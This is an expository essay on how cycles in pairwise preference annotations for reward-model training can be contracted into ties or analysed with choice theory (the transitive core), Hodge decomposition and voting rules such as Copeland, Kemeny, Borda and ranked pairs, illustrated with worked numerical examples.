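# Cycles in preference annotations: merging them into ties or keeping them as information

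## What a preference cycle is and how it is turned into a tie

A preference cycle is a closed chain of pairwise preferences, such as response A over response B, B over C, and C over A. Cycles occur in the data that developers use to train AI language models. Annotators, who may be paid workers, ordinary users or other language models, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use many thousands of these judgments to train a reward model, which gives each response a single score. No set of scores can match every preference in a cycle, so a developer who finds one has to decide what to do with it.

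One way to handle cycles is contraction, which merges all the responses that lie on common cycles into one class and treats them as tied. A tie describes the situation well if A, B and C are about equally good and the annotators were wavering, but it discards the annotators' reasons if they had one for each of the three verdicts.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers collect comparisons because people find them easy. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on that training method, that a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early and influential application in which contractors compared pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted a second or two, and the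 contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge a pair.

Text takes longer to read, and annotators may be asked for their preference in several ways. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Whatever the scale, almost everyone reduces the answer to one chosen and one rejected response before training, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. This discards the strength of the preference.

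Annotators can also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) had annotators rank between four and nine responses per prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, up to 36 of them. An annotator who ranks nine responses cannot produce a cycle among them, however inconsistent her preferences are, but she can if she judges the pairs one at a time. Whether a dataset contains cycles therefore depends partly on whether annotators were asked to rank responses together or compare them in pairs.

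The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number per response. Developers link that number to the annotators' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of 0.85 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 70%, and a lead of 1.39 raises it to 80%. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 2* that only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible by lowering the average loss, which for each comparison is −log P(chosen over rejected). A second round of training then steers the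 language model towards responses with high scores.

Suppose annotators compare four responses to one prompt and choose as follows. For each pair, the margin is the share of annotators who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.40 |
| B over C | 65% | 0.30 |
| C over A | 55% | 0.10 |
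| A over D, B over D, C over D | 80% each | 0.60 each |

No set of scores can agree with the first three rows:

1. Most annotators prefer A to B, so r(A) must be greater than r(B).
2. Most prefer B to C, so r(B) must be greater than r(C), which puts r(A) above r(C).
3. Most prefer C to A, so r(C) must be greater than r(A), and this contradicts line 2.

The three lines show that no scoring rule, whether or not it uses the Bradley–Terry formula, can give the majority's choice the higher score in all three comparisons. The formula does let us measure the conflict. Scores that reproduce the 70% and the 65% imply that 81% of annotators would choose A over C, but only 45% do in the example.

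Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair splits evenly, scores can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. In a cycle of four or more, if the third member beats the first, the first three members form a cycle. Otherwise the first beats the third, so removing the second leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three. This argument needs a majority on every pair. In a dataset with missing comparisons or even splits, a cycle of four can exist without containing a cycle of three.

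### Where cycles come from

The simplest source of cycles is annotator error. Annotators misread, get tired and click the wrong button. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in quality grows, but real people still make mistakes when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. Chance variation in which annotators answer can also produce cycles. If annotators at large were evenly divided between C and A, at least 55 in a sample of 100 would still favour C about 18% of the time. The third link in the example could be due to chance, and without it there is no cycle.

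A single person can also have a cycle that persists every time she is asked, so that even with all the time she wants, she still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a week later. This is genuine intransitivity. Lambert lists it among the reasons why human preferences do not fit a single utility scale, and says in a lecture that preferences "can be intransitive" when the options are complex, but this remark is not a measurement of how often that happens. Liu and colleagues rule it out by assuming that each person in their model has a strict ranking.

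Their model still produces cycles, because a group can have a cycle that none of its members has. In the classic example, from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, a third of the group ranks the responses A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is called a majority cycle. The running example can arise in the same way. Suppose that 35 of 100 people rank the top three A, B, C, 30 rank them B, C, A, 25 rank them C, A, B, and 10 rank them A, C, B. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 put D first and the other 80 put it last. These rankings produce every percentage in the table exactly, and nobody has made a mistake or held an inconsistent opinion.

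Cycles also arise when the criterion changes from one comparison to the next. An annotator might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone, and C to A because it is shorter. Written instructions can cause this. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness, except when one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were low. Suppose there are three responses to a low-stakes question, and B is slightly more helpful but slightly less truthful than A, and C differs from B in the same way. An annotator who follows the rule prefers A to B and B to C, because neither gain in helpfulness is large enough for the exception. The differences add up between A and C. If C is much more helpful than A but still only slightly less truthful, the exception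 applies and the annotator prefers C to A, which completes the cycle.

She would do so again the next day, so her case is also genuine intransitivity, and the sources overlap. Criteria can also shift between batches of data. In the same project, the annotators put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Pooling comparisons from the two phases would mix two standards, even if each annotator applied each standard perfectly.

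It is hard to tell from the votes how common each source is. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which they call quite high. Two annotators therefore differ on more than a quarter of comparisons, and we can't tell from this figure whether they made mistakes, disagreed about values or weighed different things.

### Contraction step by step

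Contraction uses none of this, because its only input is which option beats which. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, set out the procedure for multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that ranks options on several criteria at once. The same procedure applies to AI responses without change.

Turning a cycle into a tie starts with a graph in which each response is a point and an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser. The running example has six arrows: A to B, B to C, C to A, and one to D from each of the other three. The graph leaves out the vote percentages, so a comparison won with 55% of the votes looks the same as one won with 80%.

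The next step is to find the strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a set of responses, as large as possible, in which each response can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The arrows lead from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, so these three form one component. Arrows lead to D but none lead out of it, so D is a component on its own.

With four responses, the components are visible at a glance. For larger graphs, they are usually found with an algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972. It numbers the responses in the order it first reaches them and keeps a list of those not yet assigned to a component. Starting at A (number 1), it follows the arrows to B (2) and C (3). One arrow from C leads to D (4), which has no outgoing arrows and therefore forms a component by itself. The other leads back to A, which is still on the list, so B and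 C can both get back to A. When the search has returned to A and found no way to anything earlier, A and everything after it on the list, here B and C, form a component. The algorithm handles each response and each arrow once, so it runs in linear time, meaning that its running time grows in proportion to the total number of responses and arrows. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find cycles in the verdicts of AI judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people.

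In the last two steps, each component becomes one tied class, and the arrows between classes stay. A, B and C merge, and their three arrows to D become one, which gives a ranking with A, B and C tied for first and D below them. The new graph cannot contain a cycle, because classes on a cycle would already have been part of the same component.

Cabral and colleagues recommend the method because it involves no arbitrary choice: the same comparisons always give the same classes, and nobody has to choose which preference to drop. They also say the design "discards no information". That is fair for their software, which stores the original graph with the ranking and can list every strict order of the tied options (six for A, B and C). But a reward model trained on the ranking alone receives A and B as equals, as if the annotators had split evenly, although 70% of them preferred A.

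A small disagreement can also produce a large class. Suppose annotators rank nine responses correctly, except that in one of the 36 comparisons the worst response beats the best. This creates a cycle that runs from the best response down through the ranking to the worst and back to the best. All nine responses then form a single component, and contraction treats them as equal, which discards the 35 correct comparisons along with the wrong one.

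Ties already in the data can also cause a clear win to be erased, depending on how they are drawn. Yu and colleagues show each pair to the AI judge in both orders, and when the verdict changes with the order, they record a tie and draw an arrow each way. *Voting with the Graph* (2025), which also deals with AI judges, draws no arrow for a tie. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A clearly beats C. With two-way arrows, there is a path from C to B to A, so the three form a component and contraction would erase A's win over C. If ties have no arrows, the only arrow runs from A to C, and A's win is kept.

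Missing comparisons need care for a similar reason. The classes form a strict order if annotators have compared every pair. If some comparisons are missing, two classes may have no chain of arrows between them, and the ranking method of Cabral and colleagues would give them the same place if they fall in the same layer of the graph. That tie would treat the classes as equal when they are only incomparable, meaning that the annotations give no verdict between them.

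### How the tie reaches training

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, that add ties as a third outcome and a parameter for how common they are. Most practitioners keep the plain model and use workarounds that are older than language models. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists the standard ones: give each side half a win, give each side a full win, or ignore the tie.

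Half a win each becomes a target of one half. The loss for a tied pair is then

−½ log P(A over B) − ½ log P(B over A),

which is lowest when the two scores are equal. Training therefore pulls the scores of A and B together. Christiano and colleagues handled clips this way when a contractor called them equally good, and OpenAI did the same in *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions with the help of a web browser, by treating a preference score of zero as a "soft 50%" label.

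If a tie counts as a full win for each response, the pair enters the data twice, once with A as the chosen response and once with B. The two losses add up to twice the expression above, so training still pulls towards the same point, but the tie weighs as much as two ordinary comparisons unless the developer halves its weight.

Forgetting the tie means deleting the tied pair. The InstructGPT interface encouraged annotators to mark responses of similar quality as tied, and Ouyang and colleagues then dropped those ties before training the reward model. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) trains a language model on a graph of preferences without a separate reward model. Its method has the same effect because it allows arrows only between classes.

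Deleting the pairs within a cycle constrains the scores of A, B and C less than a target of one half does, because it leaves other evidence to determine them. In the running example, that evidence is the comparison with D. Each of the three beats D with the same 80%, so their scores would probably end up close together anyway. If A had beaten D with 90% and C had done so with only 70%, deletion would tend to leave A above C, while a target of one half would tend to narrow that gap. Christiano and colleagues made the same distinction when they collected their data. Contractors could say that two clips were equally good, which gave a target of one half, or that they could not compare them, which kept the pair out of the dataset. Similarly, a developer who contracts a cycle treats its responses as equal by training on one half, or as incomparable by deleting the pairs.

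*RENEW* (2026), a study of models that predict what will happen in a simulated environment, compares the two treatments on three puzzle tasks and finds small differences with no consistent direction. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties cut the baseline's error from 0.115 to 0.086 and raised the new method's error from 0.078 to 0.085, with wide error bars on all four figures. The ties in that experiment occurred when two predictions were equally far from the truth, so a target of one half was correct. In a contracted cycle, however, the annotators did express preferences, and a target of one half contradicts them, so the result gives little reason to think the choice is harmless for cycles.

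### The alternatives to a tie

A developer can break the cycle at its weakest link, here the 55% for C over A, which leaves the order A, B, C, D. In large graphs, finding the smallest set of arrows to remove is computationally intractable in general, so *Voting with the Graph* uses an approximation. A developer can also skip the graph and fit scores to the raw votes. Training then finds the scores whose predicted percentages come closest to the observed ones, with more weight on pairs that annotators compared more often, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Deleting every pair that lies on a cycle has the same result as contracting the cycles and then deleting the ties, because every arrow inside a strongly connected component is part of some cycle. A developer can also train a model that takes two responses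 at once and estimates the chance that people prefer the first, as in Nash learning from human feedback. Unlike a model that gives each response a single score, such a model can represent 70%, 65% and 55% together.

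## What choice theory says about inferring one person's preferences from a cycle

Every way of handling a cycle depends on what we infer about the annotator's preferences. Economists have studied how to infer a single person's preferences from choices that contradict one another, because they want to know which options would make her better off.

*The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) assumes that a person has a complete and transitive ranking of the options, but that an observer sees only her choices between pairs, some of which are mistakes. For each pair, the observer records either that she preferred one option or, if she chose each of them on different occasions, a tie. The observer then needs a rule that infers transitive preferences from any such record, including one with cycles. The rule may leave a pair undecided if the evidence conflicts too much.

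Many rules fit this description, including one that never infers anything and one that declares all options equal. Nishimura therefore proposes six conditions, or axioms, for a sensible rule:

1. Prudence: the rule may infer that x is at least as good as y only if the person preferred x to y or tied them.
2. Revealed preference: if the person preferred x to y and this preference lies on no cycle, the rule keeps it.
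3. Neutrality: renaming the options changes only the names in the result.
4. Inverse: reversing every preference in the record reverses every inferred preference.
5. Downward consistency: an inference about x and y from a large set of options must survive when the observer removes some of the others.
6. Upward consistency: if the rule makes the same inference about x and y in every set of three that contains them, it must also make it from the full record.

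Nishimura proves that exactly one rule satisfies all six. This rule, the transitive core, keeps a preference for x over y unless a third option conflicts with it. If x ≽ y means that the person preferred x to y or tied them, the core ranks x at least as high as y when, for every option z,

- z ≽ x implies z ≽ y, and
- y ≽ z implies x ≽ z.

In a record without ties, only cycles of three matter. A preference for x over y survives unless some z loses to y and beats x. To prove uniqueness, Nishimura uses the conditions to show that a rule's results on sets of three determine its results on all larger sets, and then goes through the few patterns that three options can form.

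### A tie or no verdict

Suppose one annotator has the preferences of the running example: A over B, B over C, C over A, and all three over D. The core and contraction both keep A, B and C above D, because those preferences lie on no cycle. Within the cycle, contraction returns a tie, whereas the core returns incomparability. The core drops the preference for A over B because C loses to B but beats A, and it drops the other two preferences in the cycle for similar reasons.

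Suppose an annotator chose A over B, B over C and C over A. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the cycle is unchanged. By neutrality, a rule that ranks A at least as high as B must then also rank B at least as high as C, and C at least as high as A. Because inferred preferences are transitive, the last two rankings put B at least as high as A, so A and B tie. The same argument applies to the other pairs, so a neutral rule can return only a full tie or no ranking. Prudence excludes the tie, because a tie implies that B is at least as good as A and the annotator never chose B over A.

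Contraction also breaks downward consistency. If the developer removes C from the dataset, the cycle disappears and A beats B, so whether A and B count as equal depends on whether C was included. Contraction does satisfy the other four conditions, and the only errors it can produce are false ties. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, study the transitive closure, which gives the same result as contraction when the record covers every pair. They prove that the closure never ranks x strictly above y unless the person did so herself.

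All this assumes that the annotator has a consistent ranking and made a slip. If her preferences really are intransitive, a possibility that psychologists have tested in the laboratory, there is no hidden ranking to recover, but the core still has a meaning. Nishimura and Ok distinguish the choices a person makes, which can form a cycle, from the rankings she is sure of, which cannot. They require the two to fit together: if she is sure that x is better than y, and she chooses y over z, then she also chooses x over z. The annotator cannot be sure of A over B, because she chooses B over C but does not choose A over C. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, show that the core is the largest set of rankings that meets this requirement for a person's choices. The core therefore leaves A, B and C unranked whether or not she made a mistake.

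The difference between a tie and no verdict matters because a tie supports further inferences. Suppose a developer corrects a factual error in A, and the annotator prefers the corrected version. If A, B and C are equally good, the corrected version must also be better than B and C, and a reward model that gives all three the same score will rank it above them. If the three are incomparable, we can't infer how the corrected version compares with C, and the annotator may still prefer C because it is shorter.

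Indifference and incomparability are harder to tell apart when someone has to pick a response. The blogger niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, represents incomparability as the absence of an arrow between two options, and notes in a later essay that it is hard to identify from behaviour, since a person who cannot compare two options may just choose at random. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may still be able to use a person's choices to distinguish the two. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, tried to do so with 282 people who could select several gift-card bundles from the same menu, in one treatment that forced them to choose and one that did not. Researchers can also ask annotators directly through the annotation interface, as Christiano and colleagues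 did.

If mistakes caused the cycle, a tie may still be the best single guess, even though the record does not establish one. People make more mistakes when comparing responses of similar quality, so such a cycle is some evidence that A, B and C are close. Prudence is a condition on what a developer can safely infer, and Nishimura's framework has no probabilities for comparing guesses. I think the framework shows that inferring a tie requires a further assumption about what caused the cycle, but it leaves open whether that assumption is true.

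### One wrong comparison in a long ranking

The two rules differ more in longer cycles. Nishimura considers N options ranked in order, except that the worst beats the best, as in the earlier example of nine responses. Contraction ties all N options, but the core keeps the order of the N − 2 options between the best and the worst.

The nine responses are numbered from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The preference for 4 over 5 lies on a cycle that runs from 4 to 5 to 9 to 1 and back to 4, but the core keeps it because no third response both loses to 5 and beats 4. The core drops the preference for 1 over 4 because 9 loses to 4 and beats 1. Similar conflicts remove every other comparison that involves 1 or 9. The core keeps the remaining 21 of the 36 preferences, all of them correct, while contraction keeps none.

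However, 14 of the 15 preferences that the core's cautious rule drops were also correct, and the core does not rank response 1, the one a developer would most like to identify.

Deleting every preference that lies on a cycle is even more cautious. Nishimura shows that this rule satisfies every condition except upward consistency, and in the example it leaves no verdicts. Developers who contract cycles and then drop the ties do the same thing. This wastes a lot of evidence but does not violate prudence, whereas training on the ties with a target of one half does.

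Contraction can also erase a preference that nobody would dispute. Suppose an annotator judges four responses on three criteria and prefers whichever response is better on at least two of them. Nishimura gives a set of rankings that fits this case:

| Rank | Accuracy | Tone | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | S | R |
| 2 | Q | P | S |
| 3 | R | Q | P |
| 4 | S | R | Q |

P is better than Q on all three criteria. The annotator also prefers Q to R, R to S and S to P, by two criteria to one each time, and this closes a cycle through all four. Contraction therefore declares P and Q equally good. The core keeps P above Q, and Nishimura proves that it always does so when one option is better on every criterion. The annotator has made no mistake here, so a developer could not defend the tie between P and Q as a correction of noise. (If the three columns were the rankings of three people, this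 would be a majority cycle, and contraction would tie P with Q even though all three prefer P.)

### Differences too small to notice

Ties in the record can produce another kind of cycle. Suppose A has a quality of 1.2, B 0.6 and C 0, and the annotator notices only differences greater than 1. She ties A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C. Economists call this pattern a semiorder. If each tie is drawn as arrows in both directions, the three items form a cycle, and contracting it into a tie erases her one clear preference, A over C.

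When A beats C and B ties with both, the core recovers the full order A, B, C. It ranks A above B because A beats C while B only ties with it, and it ranks B above C because B ties with A while C loses to it. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the true order whenever the options fill a continuous range of quality more than twice as wide as the smallest noticeable difference. With only a few responses, the core leaves two tied if no third response separates them, but it never puts them in the wrong order.

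This result depends on why the annotator declared the ties. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, discuss the same pattern in the repeated choices of a person who splits evenly between x and y and between x and z, but always chooses y over z. They find it more reasonable to suppose that she cannot decide how x compares with the other two. In our example, B might be a long and careful answer, and A and C a better and a worse version of a short one. The core's order would then contain two strict preferences that the annotator does not have, A over B and B over C. Prudence does not prevent this, since a recorded tie permits an inference in either direction. Contraction does no better, because it still erases the annotator's preference for A over C.

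### When comparisons are missing

Nishimura's theorem requires a judgment on every pair of options, which annotation datasets rarely include. Covering every pair among nine responses to one prompt takes 36 comparisons. A ranking supplies all 36 at once, but it cannot contain a cycle.

When pairs are missing, the core can fail even without a cycle. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B and B to C but was never asked to compare A and C. The core ranks A above B only if A does at least as well against C as B does, which her record doesn't show. The preference for B over C fails for a similar reason, so the core ranks none of the three options even though her answers are consistent, which violates the second condition. Nishimura notes that no rule satisfies all six conditions once incomplete records are allowed, and leaves open how to find a reliable method.

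Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok show that the core still exists and is transitive when records are incomplete. A developer could apply it to sparse data without risking a contradiction. But it would discard much of the data, and the theorem would no longer show that the core is the one right rule. The core suits small sets of responses that an annotator or AI judge has compared in every combination.

### Fewest reversals and Hodge decomposition

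The core withholds verdicts. A developer who needs a complete ranking has to accept more risk, and niplav compares two ways of getting one.

The first method is to find the strict ranking that requires changing the fewest arrows. When every pair has an arrow, this means reversing as few preferences as possible. The method works well when a long ranking contains a single error. In the example of nine responses, reversing the preference for 9 over 1 restores the correct order, and no other single reversal removes all the cycles. niplav gives a version with four options and finds that it also has exactly one best repair.

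However, the method has no unique answer for a cycle of three options alone, because reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle equally well. Missing comparisons add to the ambiguity. For one graph with seven options and only seven arrows, niplav's program found 49 equally good rankings out of 5,040. The search also becomes intractable for large graphs, but a computer can try all 362,880 orders of nine responses.

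The second method, Hodge decomposition, uses the margins as well as the directions. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) adapted the method from geometry and physics for use with rankings. It splits the margins into a part that scores can explain and a part that runs in cycles. It chooses the scores that minimize the sum of squared errors between the score differences and the margins. When every pair has been compared equally often, a response's score is the sum of its margins against the others divided by the number of responses.

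For A, B and C in the running example, the margins around the cycle are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. They could come from a group or from one annotator who judged each pair many times. A has a margin of 0.4 against B and −0.1 against C, so its score is 0.3 / 3 = 0.100. The scores of B and C are −0.033 and −0.067. Each margin then splits as follows:

| Preference | Margin | Difference in scores | Cyclic part |
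|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| B over C | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.267 |
| C over A | 0.100 | −0.167 | 0.267 |

The squares of the three margins add up to 0.260. The squares of their cyclic parts add up to 0.213, or about 82% of that total. The scores, which favour A slightly, account for the remaining 18%.

Jiang and colleagues call this kind of measurement a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. A large cyclic part indicates that no ranking represents the data well. They stress that a person who uses several criteria can produce one without making errors. The method also works with missing comparisons, because it fits the scores only to the pairs that someone has compared. It requires only a least-squares calculation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds a reward model on the same split.

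A dataset can have a low cyclic share overall and still contain a strong cycle among its best responses. If we add D, which loses to each of the others by 0.6, the cyclic share falls from 82% to 17%, although A, B and C are as cyclic as before. The ranking is now reliable about D but still unreliable about the other three. Jiang and colleagues describe the same situation with food. Gourmets may disagree in cycles about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and again about caviar, foie gras and truffles, while almost all of them prefer the second group to the first.

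The cyclic part can also be positive when there is no cycle. If an annotator always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, all three margins are 1. No scores fit these margins exactly, because the first two add up to a difference of 2 between A and C, so the method counts 11% of the total as cyclic. Single judgments always have a margin of 1, so they exaggerate the cyclic part in this way.

The example of nine responses shows how far the methods diverge on the same record:

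| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Contraction | All nine tied |
| Deleting every preference on a cycle | No verdicts |
| Transitive core | 2 to 8 in the correct order, no verdict on 1 or 9 |
| Fewest reversals | 1 to 9 in the correct order |
| Hodge scores, all margins 1 | 1 and 2 tied, then 3 to 7 in the correct order, then 8 and 9 tied |

The fewest-reversals method does best here because the record contains exactly one error. If the preference for 9 over 1 were genuine, the method would reverse it without warning, whereas the Hodge decomposition would at least show a large cyclic part.

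### Does contraction discard information?

Cabral and colleagues state that contraction "discards no information". Contraction does preserve which responses lie on cycles together and how the resulting classes rank against one another.

The graph already omits the margins before contraction begins. When a developer trains on the tie, the target for each pair is one half, which corresponds to a margin of zero. This removes both parts of the Hodge decomposition, which are A's small lead in the scores and the cyclic part of 0.267 on each link.

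Contraction also loses the directions of the preferences. A cycle from A to B to C and back to A has the opposite winner in every comparison from a cycle from A to C to B and back, but both contract to the same tied class. The loss grows quickly with the number of responses. Five responses form ten pairs, which allow 1,024 possible sets of strict preferences, and 544 of these contract to the same five-way tie.

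The software of Cabral and colleagues can list every strict order of a tied class, but the list does not recover the directions of the annotator's preferences. Of the six orders of A, B and C, three agree with two of those preferences and three agree with only one, yet the list presents all six as equally plausible. The class of nine has 362,880 orders, and the software stops at 50 by default.

The directions remain only in the original graph, which the software also stores. A developer who keeps the raw comparisons can likewise undo the merge later.

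## What voting theory says when the cycle comes from a group

Most preference datasets pool many annotators' judgments, so a cycle in them may be a majority cycle, with no individual error to correct. Voting theorists treat such a cycle as a disagreement and ask how the group should resolve it.

### Condorcet's paradox and Arrow's theorem

In Condorcet's example, equal camps of annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Three annotators, one per camp, are enough to produce a cycle. The majorities for A over B, B over C, and C over A each consist of a different pair of annotators. Only the annotator who ranks the responses A, B, C belongs to both of the first two majorities, so only she has to prefer A to C, and the other two outvote her.

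The three camps need not be equal in size to produce a cycle. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out that a population with only these three rankings has a cycle whenever each camp makes up less than half of it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that replacing majority voting with another rule cannot remove every difficulty. In its modern form, his theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people over at least three options into one group ranking, with ties allowed. No such rule can meet four conditions at once. It must return a complete and transitive ranking whatever the individual rankings are. If everyone prefers x to y, the group must prefer x to y (unanimity). How the group ranks x and y must depend only on how each person ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). And there must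 be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. Majority voting on each pair violates only the first condition. The theorem does not imply that any particular dataset contains a cycle, or that all rules are equally bad. Many well-known rules violate independence but meet the other three conditions. Contraction violates unanimity as well as independence, since whether A and B tie can depend on how people rank C.

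### Contraction and the Smith set

The Smith set, or top cycle, is the smallest set of options whose members each beat every option outside it by a majority. If one option beats all the others, it is a Condorcet winner and the only member of the Smith set. In the running example, the set contains A, B and C, because each of them beats D and none beats both of the others.

When no pair splits evenly, contraction amounts to declaring the Smith set tied:

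1. If one member of a tied class beats one member of another class, every member of the first beats every member of the second. Otherwise arrows would run in both directions between the classes, and contraction would have merged them.
2. The classes therefore form a strict order, and each member of the top class beats everything below it.
3. No part of the top class beats all the rest of it, because then no arrows would lead from the rest back to that part. The top class is therefore the smallest set that beats everything outside.

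If we remove the top class, the same argument applies to the remaining responses, so each lower layer is the Smith set of the responses not in a higher layer. Liu and colleagues prove that this division into layers is unique, and that a single cycle runs through all the members of any layer with more than one response. If the votes on some pairs split evenly, the layers match the Smith sets only when the developer draws arrows in both directions between the responses in each of those pairs.

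Voting theorists usually use the Smith set as a shortlist. They rule out the options outside it but don't assume that those inside are equally good. Contraction adds that assumption. The shortlist can also be very long. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) studies groups that vote on who should receive which item, such as a house. It proves that, outside a few special cases, the Smith set includes every assignment that is a unanimous improvement on at least one other. The set therefore includes many assignments that are worse for some people and better for nobody than another available assignment.

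### A preference that everyone shares

The same thing can happen with four responses and three annotators. These responses are new, although their letters are the same as in the running example.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | A | B |
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 3 | B | C | D | A |

Annotators 1 and 2 prefer A to B, 2 and 3 prefer B to C, all three prefer C to D, and 1 and 3 prefer D to A. These majority preferences form a cycle, so contraction ties all four responses. A single annotator with three criteria produced the same pattern earlier, but here the tie discards a preference that every annotator holds, C over D.

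A larger sample would not help. If each annotator stood for 100 people, the vote on C and D would be 300 to 0, and contraction would still tie them. A developer who trained on the tie would set a target of one half for a comparison on which everyone agreed, and one who deleted the tied pairs would lose that comparison.

The developer can't keep C above D and tie everything else, because if A ties with both C and D, then C ties with D. To keep the shared preference, the developer has to leave some pairs unranked or rank some other pairs strictly. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) does the second. Its method removes arrows to break the cycles, then finds rewards that respect the remaining arrows, and it provably never removes a unanimous preference.

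### What can be said for the tie

The best argument for contraction is symmetry. In Condorcet's example, as in a single annotator's cycle of three, every response is in the same position, so a rule that treats all responses alike and all annotators alike cannot put one response ahead of the others. To break the cycle at one link, a developer would have to toss a coin or use something irrelevant, such as the order in which the responses are stored, whereas contraction avoids that arbitrary choice.

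This argument covers fewer cases than contraction does. In the running example, the three margins are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, so the cycle is symmetric only if we ignore them. In the example with four responses, the arrows are asymmetric even without the margins, because B and C each win two comparisons while A and D each win one.

Copeland's rule ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Like contraction, it uses only the arrows, treats all responses alike and needs no coin toss. It also ties A, B and C in a cycle of three, but in the example with four it ties B and C above A and D. It never ties two responses when everyone prefers one of them to the other. If everyone prefers C to D, then anyone who prefers D to some other response also prefers C to it, so C wins every contest that D wins and beats D as well. The need to treat all responses alike is therefore no reason to override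 a unanimous preference.

Some developers apply Copeland's rule without intending to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) says that many projects reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting a Bradley–Terry model, and that the resulting rewards follow the number of majority wins. In the running example, this would tie A, B and C even if nobody had contracted the cycle.

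### Rules that use the margins

If the developer has kept the vote shares, several older rules can rank the responses in a cycle.

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with as many individual votes as possible. In the running example, the order A, B, C agrees with 70% of the votes on A and B, 65% of those on B and C, and 45% of those on A and C, for a total of 180 points. The next best order is C, A, B with 160. D loses to every other option, so it goes last.

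Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. Here it accepts the three wins over D, then A over B and B over C. It rejects C over A, so the ranking is again A, B, C, D.

The Borda rule scores each response by its average share of the vote against the others. A gets 65%, B 58%, C 57% and D 20%, so the order is again A, B, C, D. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on every pair gives the same order as Borda.

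Real cycles can have links of very different strength. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, in which Resnick beat Manigo by 557 votes, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Contraction would put the three candidates in a tie, while ranked pairs would drop the 46-vote link and elect Hutchinson. In a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, the margins in the cycle were 225, 73 and 15 among roughly 10,000 voters, so a tie would have been a fair approximation.

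The rules do not always agree with one another:

| Rule | Running example | Four responses, C over D unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | A, B and C tied, then D | All four tied |
| Copeland | A, B and C tied, then D | B and C tied, then A and D tied |
| Kemeny | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A |
| Ranked pairs | A, B, C, D | C above D, the rest depends on how equal margins are ordered |
| Borda | A, B, C, D | C, B, A, D |

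In the second example, Kemeny puts B first and Borda puts C first. A defender of the tie could fairly reply that choosing between these rules is also arbitrary. But every rule in the table except contraction keeps C above D.

Borda has weaknesses too. Halpern and colleagues stress that near-copies of a response can change the Borda ranking, and language models often give the same answer in slightly different words. If two near-copies of C are added to the running example, B overtakes A, because B does well against C and is now also compared with C's two copies. Contraction is unaffected because the copies join the tied class.

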